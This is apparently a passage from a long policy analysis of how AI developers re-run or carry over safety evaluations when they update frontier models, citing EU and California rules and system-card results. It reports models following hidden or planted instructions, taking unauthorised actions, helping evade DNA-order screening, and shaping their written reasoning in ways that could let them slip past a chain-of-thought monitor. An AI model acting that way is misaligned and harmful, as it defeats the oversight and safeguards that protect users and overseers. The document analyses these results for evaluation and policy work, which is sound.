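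This arrangement has some force because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. But a developer can revise its criteria as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and a vague definition would be hard to enforce. The penalty provision applies only to large developers, so smaller ones have a duty but no matching fine.

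By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include "substantially modified", so legislators would have to address that phrase separately.

The law covers a narrower range of harms than many developers test for. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a new version gave worse answers to people in distress, the developer might still have to report on it as a substantially modified model, but the report would not have to include the test results that showed the decline.

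### One update under both sets of rules

The August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the rules apply together. The steps below assume that the August and July versions came from the same pre-training run and that both exceed the EU and California compute thresholds.

1. Under the EU guidelines, the August version is still the same model, so OpenAI does not have to notify the Commission again. It does have to update its technical documentation.
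2. OpenAI runs lighter tests at the trigger points in its framework and asks whether the results undermine its existing case for accepting the risks. The modest changes in the biology and cybersecurity scores suggest that they don't, but OpenAI also has to consider loss of control and harmful manipulation.
3. If the case no longer holds, OpenAI has to complete a full assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the new version on 6 August. If it approved the report on 5 August, the AI Office would normally receive it by 12 August.
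4. OpenAI may use the July version as a safe reference model if that version has passed a full assessment. For this comparison, the Code treats the two versions separately, even though they are one model under the guidelines.
5. If the case still holds, the next regular report is due six months after the last one. OpenAI might not owe it, because the release of GPT-6 Astra in September probably means that GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer among its most capable models.
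6. In California, OpenAI applies the criteria in its own framework. If the August version is substantially modified, OpenAI has to publish a transparency report by 6 August. The safety document it released with the update could serve that purpose if it contains the required summaries.

New tools, such as those GPT-6 Astra gained with dots, could lead to a different legal result. The Code of Practice lists additional tools as a possible reason to update a Model Report. California's law refers to a modified version of the model, and it is unclear whether adding tools without changing the weights creates such a version.

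### New York, Congress and China

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely. Disputes about what counts as a modified version of a model could therefore arise in both states.

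Federal law could displace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described a House draft in June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described Senate negotiations in September on a bill that would also override state AI laws. Neither proposal would override state law unless Congress passed it. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but did not repeal them.

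SB 53 also allows developers to report safety incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead, if California's Office of Emergency Services designates one. This option applies only to incident reports and would not replace the transparency report for a modified model.

China's approach is closer to a direct rule about re-testing. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, calls for providers of generative AI services to repeat their own security assessment after important model updates, but doesn't define "important". GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that grew out of this document, appears to keep the same approach.

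### Disputes over particular releases

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level and that the company had released the model without them.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about safeguards rather than a missing report, but the same problem could easily arise over "substantially modified", because the company also defines that term.

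In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the voluntary commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety document only weeks later. The company replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had undergone safety checks, including by outside testers.

Google had labelled the March version experimental. That label alone would not exempt a release under California's SB 53, which excludes a release from "deployment" only if the developer's primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

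### One model or many versions

If "model" means a whole line of development, one report can cover many versions that behave differently, but if it means a single version, each update needs its own assessment.

The time that full evaluations take is a serious argument for the broad definition. The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. At 20 days each, evaluating the four Sol models of July to September 2026 one after another would have taken 80 business days, and the period had only about 65. A company could run some evaluations in parallel, but it would probably also cut corners, as Anthropic found when it tried to run comprehensive tests every three months.

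The broad definition also means that a developer can't escape the EU's duties by renaming an update or splitting its training into small stages. For risk assessment, the Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, along with the most advanced and widely used ones. This matters for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share a model but have different filters.

The main argument for the snapshot definition is that, in tests, versions from the same family can differ sharply in how often they break rules or give harmful answers. A single report may therefore hide the version that most needs attention. Under the snapshot definition, auditors would also not have to argue with the company about whether a change was material.

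The broad definition seems better for deciding who is responsible, while the snapshot definition seems better for deciding what a test result proves. The Code of Practice partly combines them by requiring one report that describes the different versions. It also allows one report for several models if the company's assessment of one makes no sense without the others. But the Code requires only a description of each version. If companies also had to put the exact snapshot identifier beside every result, the AI Office could see which versions they had tested, without requiring a full assessment of each one.

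## When one model's results can stand for another

A developer that sells several versions of a model rarely runs every safety test on each one. It tests one version fully and applies some of the results to the others. This is reasonable if the tested version is about as capable as the untested one, or more capable, in the area being tested, and both have the same safeguards.

If a model scores below the danger threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities, a weaker model should too, but a weaker model's pass is little evidence that a stronger one would pass. Results from tests of behaviour don't carry over from stronger to weaker models in the same way, because a less capable model can easily be worse at refusing harmful requests or staying within its instructions.

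### When a stronger model sets a limit

OpenAI relied on this argument for GPT-6 Luna, the least capable of the three GPT-6 models it released in September 2026. Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four biology tests for the High level. OpenAI therefore did not give it the four harder tests for the Critical level, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed below every threshold. The decision assumes that a model weaker on the easier tests will also be weaker on the harder ones.

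The results of the models that did take the harder tests show that this is only roughly true:

| Critical-level biology test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of virus shells | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.273 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.463 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses (lower scores are more dangerous) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.9 | 12.58 |

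Astra is the strongest of the three OpenAI models, but GPT-6 Sol beat it on two of the four tests. Those leads are tiny and could easily be noise. The last row is more of a problem because GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.95 points of the threshold, while Astra came only within 3.18. Anyone who assumed GPT-5.6 Sol was no closer to the threshold than Astra would have overestimated the older model's margin by more than half.

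A developer can allow for such reversals by carrying a result over only if

m > r + e

where m is the distance between the tested model's score and the threshold, r is the largest lead that a supposedly weaker model has had over a stronger one on comparable tests, and e is an allowance for measurement error. On the virus-shell test, GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.071 below the threshold and the largest reversal was 0.006, so Luna had plenty of room. On the last test, the margin was 1.95 and the largest reversal 1.23. Skipping that one still looks defensible, but less comfortably.

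The ranking is much clearer in cybersecurity. On Sandbox Bench, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each succeeded against one. But on a benchmark of professional computer tasks, Terra matched Astra at a tenth of the price per token, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. Price is therefore a bad way to decide which model in a family is stronger, and someone with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with Terra.

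### Why behaviour results don't transfer

In one of OpenAI's tests, a model doing a browsing task can come across a message board where other agents appear to ask it to take unauthorised actions, such as disclosing private information. GPT-6 Sol took the unauthorised action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra and Luna never did. Sol ranks between the other two GPT-6 models in ability, so a ranking by ability would not have predicted that only Sol would fail.

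In the GPT-5.6 family, too, a more capable model was less resistant to attack. In OpenAI's tests of resistance to instructions hidden in search results and other tool output, Terra scored 0.946, Sol, which is more capable than Terra, scored 0.910, and Luna scored 0.897. OpenAI forecast rule-breaking in ordinary use only for Sol, so the forecast is no guide to how Terra or Luna will behave.

Safeguards can also differ between models in the same family. OpenAI's new activation classifiers monitor a model's internal state and can stop an unsafe answer midway. OpenAI rates all three GPT-5.6 models High in biology and cybersecurity, but it describes these classifiers as protecting Sol and Terra, so a test of Sol with them switched on is not evidence about Luna.

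Even an identical safeguard may work on one model and not on another. Some of OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. To test how well models can control this reasoning, OpenAI told them to write it in a particular way, such as in alternating capitals. Among reasoning texts of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 23.2%. Astra could therefore more easily keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, so a monitor that reliably catches misbehavior by Sol may miss it in Astra.

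### The dispute over Pro models

OpenAI's "Pro" settings use the same weights as the ordinary model but run more computation in parallel on each question. When the company released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the system card, or safety document, for o3. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that a system card is supposed to cover more than the model. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so.

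OpenAI called gpt-5-thinking's results "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5's Pro setting. It made an exception for biology and tested the Pro setting separately, because gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold and extra computation might push the score up.

The dispute resumed in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outside researchers objected that they could find no safety results for what was probably the best model in the world at some dangerous tasks. They had noticed the gap by accident, when they spent $6,000 running biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and got noticeably higher scores. They later accepted that Pro was probably the same model using more computation, and they thought catastrophic misuse was very unlikely, mainly because of OpenAI's filters. Nobody outside the company knows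 whether it tested GPT-5.4 Pro privately.

There is a decent argument for OpenAI's position. Any customer can imitate a Pro setting by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model pick the best answer. A sound assessment of the ordinary model should already allow for this, and if it does, Pro adds little.

But that depends on how the developer ran the tests. Of the four High-level biology tests in the GPT-6 results, three score a single attempt and only one combines 32 answers. GPT-6 Sol got 44.4% on one of the single-attempt tests, which is about repairing laboratory protocols and has a threshold of 54%. If every attempt had an independent 44.4% chance of success and the system always recognised a right answer, two attempts would be enough to reach

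1 − (1 − 0.444)² = 69%.

The real gain would be smaller, because a model tends to fail the same hard questions again and can't always identify which of its answers is correct. Still, a gain of less than ten points would be enough to cross the threshold.

Extra computation probably affects refusals less, though it could still matter. If a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, eight independent attempts will include at least one harmful answer about 15% of the time. Whether the user sees it depends on how the system chooses between a refusal and an answer that looks more helpful. Running a few hundred prompts in the Pro setting would show whether this is a real problem.

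In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still treated the ordinary model's results as generally good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but OpenAI tested Pro separately wherever it judged that the Pro setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. Biology was evidently one such area, because OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), on a biology model built from GPT-5.5, includes biology scores for Pro. Using roughly ten times the computation per answer, Pro did better than the specialised model on virology and the creation of biological threats, subjects that the specialised model's extra training had not targeted.

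This policy is better than a blanket proxy. OpenAI could improve it by naming the tests it chose not to repeat and saying how far each result was from the threshold, so that readers could judge the decision.

### Specialised models

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5 with further training for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI repeated the biology tests and found that the model was no more capable at cybersecurity than GPT-5.5. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI relied on the GPT-5.5 assessment because the extra training data was unrelated to it. It published no results for other areas, saying that Rosalind's abilities there were comparable to GPT-5.5's and its safety training was the same.

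The capability half of this argument is persuasive. More biology data is unlikely to make a model much better at AI research, and even within biology the gains were uneven. Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology troubleshooting.

The part of the argument about behaviour is weaker. Two models can receive the same safety training and still behave differently, because later training can undo some of it, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI also trained Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. A model that has learned to refuse less in one field may refuse less in others, and OpenAI could easily have checked this with a sample of prompts about subjects such as weapons or fraud.

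None of GPT-5.5's safeguard results carry over to Rosalind. Tests of whether an attacker could get past GPT-5.5's filters don't apply because Rosalind has no automated system that blocks dangerous answers in real time. OpenAI instead vets the organisations that use Rosalind, monitors their use and requires them to control access. The main risk is that the wrong person gets an account or that an approved scientist misuses one.

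OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers more than the previous version's card. It has separate sections on cybersecurity and self-improvement, and it adds the four Critical-level biology tests. Adding these tests makes sense because a general model's score can't serve as an upper limit for a model trained to be better at biology.

### Several agents at once

xAI offers Grok 4.20 in two modes, one with a single agent and one in which several agents work together. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives results for both modes on some tests and for the single agent only on others:

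| Test (lower is better) | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answers them when a user tries to trick it | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Changes a right answer to please the user | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Error in stated confidence | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Carries out malicious tasks with tools | 0.30 | Not reported |
| Follows hostile instructions hidden in its data | 0.33 | Not reported |
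| Lies under pressure | 0.27 | Not reported |

Refusals barely changed between the two modes of the same Grok 4.20 release, which supports carrying over simple chat results. But on very hard questions, the gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy grew by more than a third.

The missing results are mostly from the tests that matter most for a group of agents. One agent that reads a hostile instruction could pass it on to the rest, and a group could divide a malicious task into parts that each look harmless. The single agent carried out 30% of malicious tasks and fell for 33% of hidden instructions, which left no comfortable margin for the multi-agent mode to do worse. xAI left out the lying test because it requires changes to the system prompt that would interfere with each agent's instructions, but the company gave no such reason for leaving out the other two.

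xAI also ran its biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and manipulation tests only on the single agent. This gets the argument backwards, because several agents working together may well be more capable than one, and so the single agent's scores can't set an upper limit. On a set of hacking challenges, for example, it succeeded 53% of the time, and the multi-agent mode could plausibly do better.

### Later models documented by addendum

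An addendum may contain a full set of new tests, even if it looks like a carried-over result because it refers the reader to an earlier card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) described the safeguards for those models as largely the same as GPT-5's. Reusing a description is harmless if it is still accurate, but it doesn't show that the safeguards work equally well on the new model.

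OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 with *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Although Astra had recently taken the same kinds of test, the addendum has separate sections on difficult prompts, users under 18, images, mental health, hidden instructions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). It also covers whether Terra respects warnings and is honest with users. OpenAI had done much the same for a smaller change earlier that month. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published about two weeks after those models first appeared in the Astra card, has its own sections on most of these subjects.

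OpenAI does not appear to assume that one model's behaviour results apply to others in the same family, even when it documents them together. Anyone citing a score from a combined document should check which model produced it.

### New uses of an unchanged model

In an expansion the weights stay the same, so tests of the model alone usually remain valid. Results that depended on its tools, its users or the filters around it may no longer hold.

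**New tools.** For its always-on dots agents, OpenAI kept Astra's capability ratings and tested what long, unsupervised work might change. When the search tool was broken, Astra failed to report it in 1.6% of cases normally, and in 2.5% to 3.3% with a time budget like the one dots use. When the agent's permissions or instructions were changed partway through a task, it responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases. Human testers also found problems with how dots handled sensitive information, so OpenAI tightened the rules on asking for confirmation and repeated some of the scenarios.

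OpenAI checked the cybersecurity filters more lightly, by sending requests through both dots and Codex. The filters blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attack testing in both products. They blocked 87.5% of high-risk requests in dots, compared with 85% in Codex. This spot-check is sensible because the developer can run the full set of tests if the two products differ.

The cybersecurity rating was safe to carry over because Astra was already at Critical, the highest level. The case for carrying over the biology rating is less clear, because Astra is at High there and an agent with its own computer and much more time might do better than the model did in the original tests. At least the virus-shell test, on which Astra came closest to the Critical threshold, would have been worth repeating under the conditions in which dots work.

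**New input types.** A model's text results still hold after its developer enables image input, but they give little idea of how the model handles pictures, as Ford, Van Doren and Dix found with GPT-5. Images can also reveal new abilities. The score for interpreting figures from biology papers rose from 29% with Grok 4 to 66% with Grok 4.20, an increase xAI attributes to training on images. Grok 4.20 was a new model, but a developer that enables image input on an old one should also repeat the capability tests that involve diagrams and photographs.

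**New languages.** A capability score in English is usually a reasonable upper limit for a language the model knows less well. Refusal results are harder to carry over, because safety training may have included few examples in that language. xAI names Hindi among the major languages Grok 4.20 supports, along with several dozen others, but its refusal test covers only English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. The test's violation rate of zero is therefore weak evidence about refusals in Hindi.

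**Users under 18.** OpenAI applies stricter rules to teenagers on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods, and trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with them. An answer that passes the adult test can fail the one for teenagers. Regrading the old answers under the stricter rules would catch some of these failures but would miss those on questions that only teenagers ask. Capability results still hold. OpenAI ran its tests for this group with the protections for teenagers switched on, so the scores don't cover a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult.

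Opening a restricted model to the public doesn't change what it can do, but it removes the user vetting that may have justified the release. If OpenAI offered Rosalind to everyone, its biology scores would still be valid, but the argument that its safeguards are sufficient would fail. Forecasts of how often a model misbehaves also no longer apply, because new users make different requests. OpenAI treats results from its employees' coding sessions as a signal about internal risk, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

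**Weaker filters.** OpenAI runs its main behaviour tests without system-level filters, so those results still apply if it later relaxes the filters. Any result measured with the filters on must be discarded. Results measured with the model's usual refusals also don't carry over to customers for whom the developer has relaxed them. For example, approved users of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme can use GPT-6 Sol and Luna with fewer cybersecurity refusals, so the published refusal scores for ordinary users don't apply to them.

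### Which results to keep

In the table below, a spot-check means running a small sample of the old test and repeating the whole test if the sample gives a different result.

| Change | Capability tests | Behaviour tests | Safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation per answer | Run again: extra attempts can raise scores | Spot-check: the weights are the same, but choosing among answers may favour harmful ones | Spot-check: monitors may handle longer reasoning differently |
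| Smaller sibling | Carry over: a stronger model sets a limit, if its margin is wide enough | Run again: behaviour doesn't follow size | Run again: siblings may have different filters |
| Specialised model | Run again in its own field, where training raised ability; spot-check elsewhere | Run again in its field; spot-check elsewhere, because refusals may have weakened | Run again: vetting may have replaced filters |
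| Several agents | Run again: a group may succeed where one agent fails | Run again: agents can pass on errors and hostile instructions | Run again: filters may miss a task split into harmless-looking parts |
| Later family member | Spot-check: a quick test shows whether an earlier model still sets a limit | Run again: new training can change any behaviour | Spot-check: the same filter may work less well on a new model |
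| New tools | Run again: tools and longer runs can raise scores, unless the rating is already at the top | Run again: the model can do more damage and reads more text from strangers | Spot-check: compare block rates in the old and new products |
| New input types | Run again on tasks that use the new input | Run again with the new input: text results don't cover it | Run again: a text filter may miss an image |
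| New languages | Carry over: scores are usually highest in the best-known languages | Run again: safety training may be thin in the new language | Run again: filters may not recognise the request |
| Users under 18 | Carry over: the model's abilities are the same | Run again: stricter rules apply | Run again: age detection and protections for teenagers are new safeguards |
| Wider access | Carry over: the model's abilities are the same | Spot-check: new users make different requests | Run again: vetting no longer keeps attackers out |
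| Weaker filters | Carry over, if the original tests had no filters | Carry over, if the original tests had no filters | Run again: the old block rates no longer apply |

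## Choosing which tests to run again: the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6

OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna for ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, four weeks after releasing the GPT-5.6 family. In its card for the update, OpenAI reported new results for most of its safety tests and gave reasons for three shortcuts, which probably didn't hide anything serious. It also left out several other tests without comment, which is harder to defend.

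### What OpenAI ran

| Subject | Tests with August results | Tests without August results |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Difficult prompts, images and a new set for users under 18 | Forecast of violations in ordinary use |
| Distress | Long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance | |
| Attacks | Jailbreaks, and hostile instructions hidden in connected services | Instructions hidden in search results and function calls; attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker |
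| Accuracy | Medical conversations, and prompts likely to cause factual errors | |
| Biology | Six of seven tests | Packaging of virus shells |
| Cybersecurity | Hacking challenges, web vulnerabilities and simulated networks, all on near-final versions | Four tests, including the only one for the Critical level |
| AI self-improvement | None | All |
| Actions on a user's computer | None | Overwriting users' data; asking before risky steps |

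The choice of tests mostly fits the update. OpenAI had tuned Sol for everyday conversation and was about to make Luna the default for free users, so it had good reason to test how the models respond to teenagers and people in distress. It kept the July version of Sol in Codex and ChatGPT Work, where a model is most likely to edit someone's files, so testing whether the August version overwrites users' files was less urgent.

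### Lowest and highest reasoning settings

OpenAI ran the behaviour tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most users get, and the capability tests at the highest, which a determined attacker would choose.

The behaviour scores don't cover ordinary users who choose more reasoning. The same update gave Plus and Pro users a slider for how much effort ChatGPT puts into a response, and OpenAI planned to give free users a "Think" button the following week.

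Kaplan's experiment suggests that the lowest reasoning setting is often the harsher test, since a model trained on harmful advice looked far worse with reasoning off. But Kaplan used two small models, so the result may not hold for Sol on every subject. OpenAI could check by running a few hundred of the same prompts at the highest setting. In July it had shown how performance changed across several levels of effort, so it already had the means to do this.

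### The capability results

OpenAI used four biology tests for the High level and had three for Critical, of which it ran two.

| Biology test | Level | Threshold | August Sol | August Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | Above | Above |
| Repairing published lab protocols | High | 54% | 44.14% | Below |
| Hands-on knowledge, counting refusals as correct | High | 80% | Above | 82.97% |
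| Repairing unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | Above | Above |
| Picking out the protein that binds to a target | Critical | 30% | 5.27% | Not reported |
| Designing DNA that binds to certain proteins | Critical | 90% | 12.55% | Not reported |

The two Critical-level tests are much closer to design work than to troubleshooting. In the first, the model has to pick the one protein that binds from five similar ones, using predicted 3D structures, a computer and a browser. OpenAI chose proteins that standard prediction software had rated highly, so the model can't succeed just by picking the highest-rated one. In the second, the model competes on 550 tasks against Ledidi, a free design program, and its score is the share of tasks it wins.

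In cybersecurity, both models exceeded the High level on OpenAI's set of hacking challenges. Sol scored 97.06%, so that test can no longer measure much improvement. On CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications without seeing their source code, Sol scored above the High level but Luna scored below it. OpenAI still rated both models High.

OpenAI also tested the models on 13 simulated networks and recorded a pass if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Sol passed 10 of the 12 networks for which it has a result, Luna passed 8 of 13, and the older GPT-5.5 passed 12 of 13. This measure is crude because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all 16 attempts about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). Sol's failure on a network that GPT-5.5 passed is therefore weak evidence that Sol is worse at hacking.

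### Three inferences

Each shortcut replaces a test with an argument:

| Shortcut | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the virus-shell test | Critical requires a majority of three tests above their thresholds, and two are already below | The third result can't change the rating |
| Run the cyber tests on near-final versions | Those versions were below Critical, and OpenAI added no new training designed to improve hacking | The released models are below Critical |
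| Skip the self-improvement tests | The July Sol was below High, and the August Sol has similar general ability | The August Sol is below High |

### Skipping a test because the vote is settled

The first inference is logically valid. If a rating requires at least k of n tests to exceed their thresholds, the remaining tests can't change the outcome once n − k + 1 tests have failed to exceed theirs. When the rating requires two of three tests, two low results are enough to rule it out. If a single high result were enough for the rating (k = 1), OpenAI would have had to run all three tests to rule it out.

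Whether a majority rule makes sense depends on what the tests measure. OpenAI regards designing new pathogens as an important bottleneck. If all three tests are rough measures of that one ability, requiring a majority keeps one noisy result from deciding the outcome. But predicting how virus shells package, choosing proteins and designing DNA are also separate skills, and a model could become dangerously good at one of them without meeting the majority rule.

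The rule also led OpenAI to skip the test on which the July Sol had come closest to the threshold. The model had scored 0.529 on virus shells, which is 88% of the 0.600 threshold. It had reached 7.6% on protein binding against a threshold of 30%, and 13.7% on DNA design against 90%. These scales aren't really comparable, but the difference in margin is large. OpenAI could have run the virus-shell test and one of the others, then skipped the third if both scores were low. That would have taken the same number of tests and produced more useful information.

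The August Sol would almost certainly have scored low on the skipped test, since even the much stronger GPT-6 Astra later scored about the same as the July Sol. The August Sol also did slightly worse than the July Sol on both of the Critical-level tests OpenAI ran. Running a sample of the virus-shell questions in August would have confirmed the low score without any laboratory work.

For GPT-Rosalind-6 in October, OpenAI used the virus-shell test and three newer tests at the Critical level, but neither of the two tests that had decided the August vote. A reason for skipping a test can therefore stop applying when the developer changes its set of tests, even if the model stays the same.

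The majority rule would also have let OpenAI skip a High-level biology test, because three of the four were above their thresholds. OpenAI ran all four. The fourth, on published lab protocols, was the only one Sol had not already passed, so it is the most useful for monitoring the next version.

### Testing a near-final checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Large tests take time, so developers often run them on a late checkpoint while training continues. OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests this way in August and called the checkpoints "representative", but it didn't give their dates or say how much training followed.

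The second premise is the weak point because it is about what OpenAI intended the later training to do, and training for some other purpose, such as better programming or more persistence on long tasks, could also make a model better at hacking. Converting the final weights to a format that is cheaper to run could raise or lower the test results. The inference is much more reliable if the later training was a short round of tuning for tone than if it was another month of reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't tell which OpenAI did.

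SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides evidence on what can change shortly before release. SecureBio received access on 26 October, three weeks before the launch, and tested four variants that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. All scored between about 59% and 62% on SecureBio's virology test.

SecureBio asked the model for help getting around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters off, the first variant refused 2.1% of the requests. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion, and an attacker might then have used the same method on the original sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full set of filters had blocked all of the requests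 from the start.

This weakly supports relying on capability scores from a slightly older version. The support is weak because SecureBio left refused questions out of the virology scores, which removes one source of variation, and because the variants didn't differ by further training, whereas two checkpoints do. The evidence against relying on an older version's refusal scores is clearer, since a score from 26 October would have been badly wrong by launch day.

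It therefore matters whether OpenAI's August refusal scores for cybersecurity came from the checkpoints or the released models. OpenAI writes that all the cyber results "shared below" come from the checkpoints, which, read literally, includes the refusal scores several pages later. But it introduces those scores as results for the updated models. The column headings don't settle the question, because OpenAI also uses the label "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)" for the checkpoint in the network tests.

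OpenAI drew criticism for this in 2024, when it ran the severe-risk tests for its reasoning model o1 on a near-final checkpoint. The blogger thezvi objected that the system card wasn't about the model OpenAI had released. OpenAI said, much as it did in 2026, that the later training had made only incremental improvements, such as better instruction-following.

A check on the released model can be small. To test capability, OpenAI could repeat the two networks that Sol failed, with 16 attempts at each, because a new success would be a warning. To test refusals, 20 prompts are enough to catch a collapse like the one SecureBio found. If a model that used to refuse every prompt now refuses 90% of the time, 20 prompts have an 88% chance of revealing at least one failure.

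### Inferring one ability from others

OpenAI's argument for skipping the self-improvement tests is the loosest of the three. OpenAI says the August Sol performed like the July one on "several intelligence evaluations" but doesn't name them or give the scores. It also doesn't say how far below the High threshold the July model was. Rough similarity would be enough if the July model was far below it, but if it was close, a small gain in research ability could have pushed the August model over the threshold without showing up in a general score.

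Averages can stay similar despite large changes, as Sheng and Lu found with Llama 3.1. AI research also requires skills that many intelligence tests barely measure, such as running an experiment for hours and noticing that it has failed.

Still, OpenAI's conclusion is probably right. Tuning a model for everyday conversation is unlikely to make it able to do an AI researcher's work, and the two biology scores OpenAI published for both versions suggest that the updated model is, if anything, slightly less capable. OpenAI could reasonably have checked this by running one automated research task on both versions with the same limit on computation.

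OpenAI's stated reason mentions only Sol, so this argument doesn't cover Luna. OpenAI presumably assumed that Luna would be weaker because it is smaller. That is usually a fair assumption about capability, but OpenAI should have stated it.

### Tests missing without a reason

The most important unexplained gap is in cybersecurity. OpenAI lists one test for the Critical level, VulnLMP, which measures whether a model can find flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI gives no results for either August model on VulnLMP or on three other tests from the same list, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro.

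OpenAI concluded that both models were below Critical because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions. The table of simulated networks has no July column, so readers can't check the comparison there. A model could also match its predecessor on tests for the High level and still be better at the harder work that VulnLMP covers. OpenAI may have run VulnLMP privately or carried over the July result, and it could have said which in one sentence.

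Luna has no published results on any Critical-level biology test, though OpenAI concluded that neither Luna nor Sol was Critical. Sol is generally stronger, so its results are a reasonable upper limit for Luna's. But Luna scored higher on hands-on biology knowledge when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, so Sol isn't ahead on every test.

For hidden instructions, OpenAI published scores from only the easier half of the July tests. The August version of Sol scored 1.000 on instructions hidden in connected services. Every earlier model in the comparison had scored at least 0.998, so the test could reveal a sharp decline but had almost no room to show progress. A change would be much easier to see on instructions hidden in search results and function calls, where the July version had scored only 0.910. OpenAI described that test in August but published no score. It also wrote that Luna performed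 on a par with earlier models on hidden instructions, without giving Luna's score.

The missing forecast of violations in ordinary use is also odd, because the August Sol runs only in chat and the forecasting method suits chat models best. OpenAI based the July forecast on past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI tried the new model on live users before the full release, which may have served the same purpose, but it published no rates from that trial.

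### Is this typical?

OpenAI's later updates repeat much the same behaviour tests. For the October update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI covered the same behaviour subjects as in August and added alignment tests of whether the models obey restrictions, heed warnings and avoid deceiving users. It ran several of the same alignment tests on GPT-6.1 Terra later that month, and also tested whether Terra declines to exploit a planted temptation while struggling with a difficult hacking problem.

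Capability testing varies more with the size of the change. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a new flagship, includes capability tests in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. GPT-Rosalind-6 had further training in the life sciences, and most of its risk tests are in biology. The August update retuned GPT-5.6 for chat, so lighter capability testing was consistent with OpenAI's practice with other models.

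OpenAI's earlier updates had a narrower scope. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a change meant to help ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. OpenAI tested mental health, emotional reliance and resistance to jailbreaks, comparing the new version with the one from 15 August. It deployed the change on 3 October and published the results 24 days later, on 27 October. For the August 2026 update, it published the results on the day of release.

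Anthropic also tests selectively, as it did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For some dangerous capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7, it reported the highest score from several snapshots. This is a better way to catch gains made late in training, which will show up in the results if the final snapshot is among those tested.

### A procedure for choosing tests

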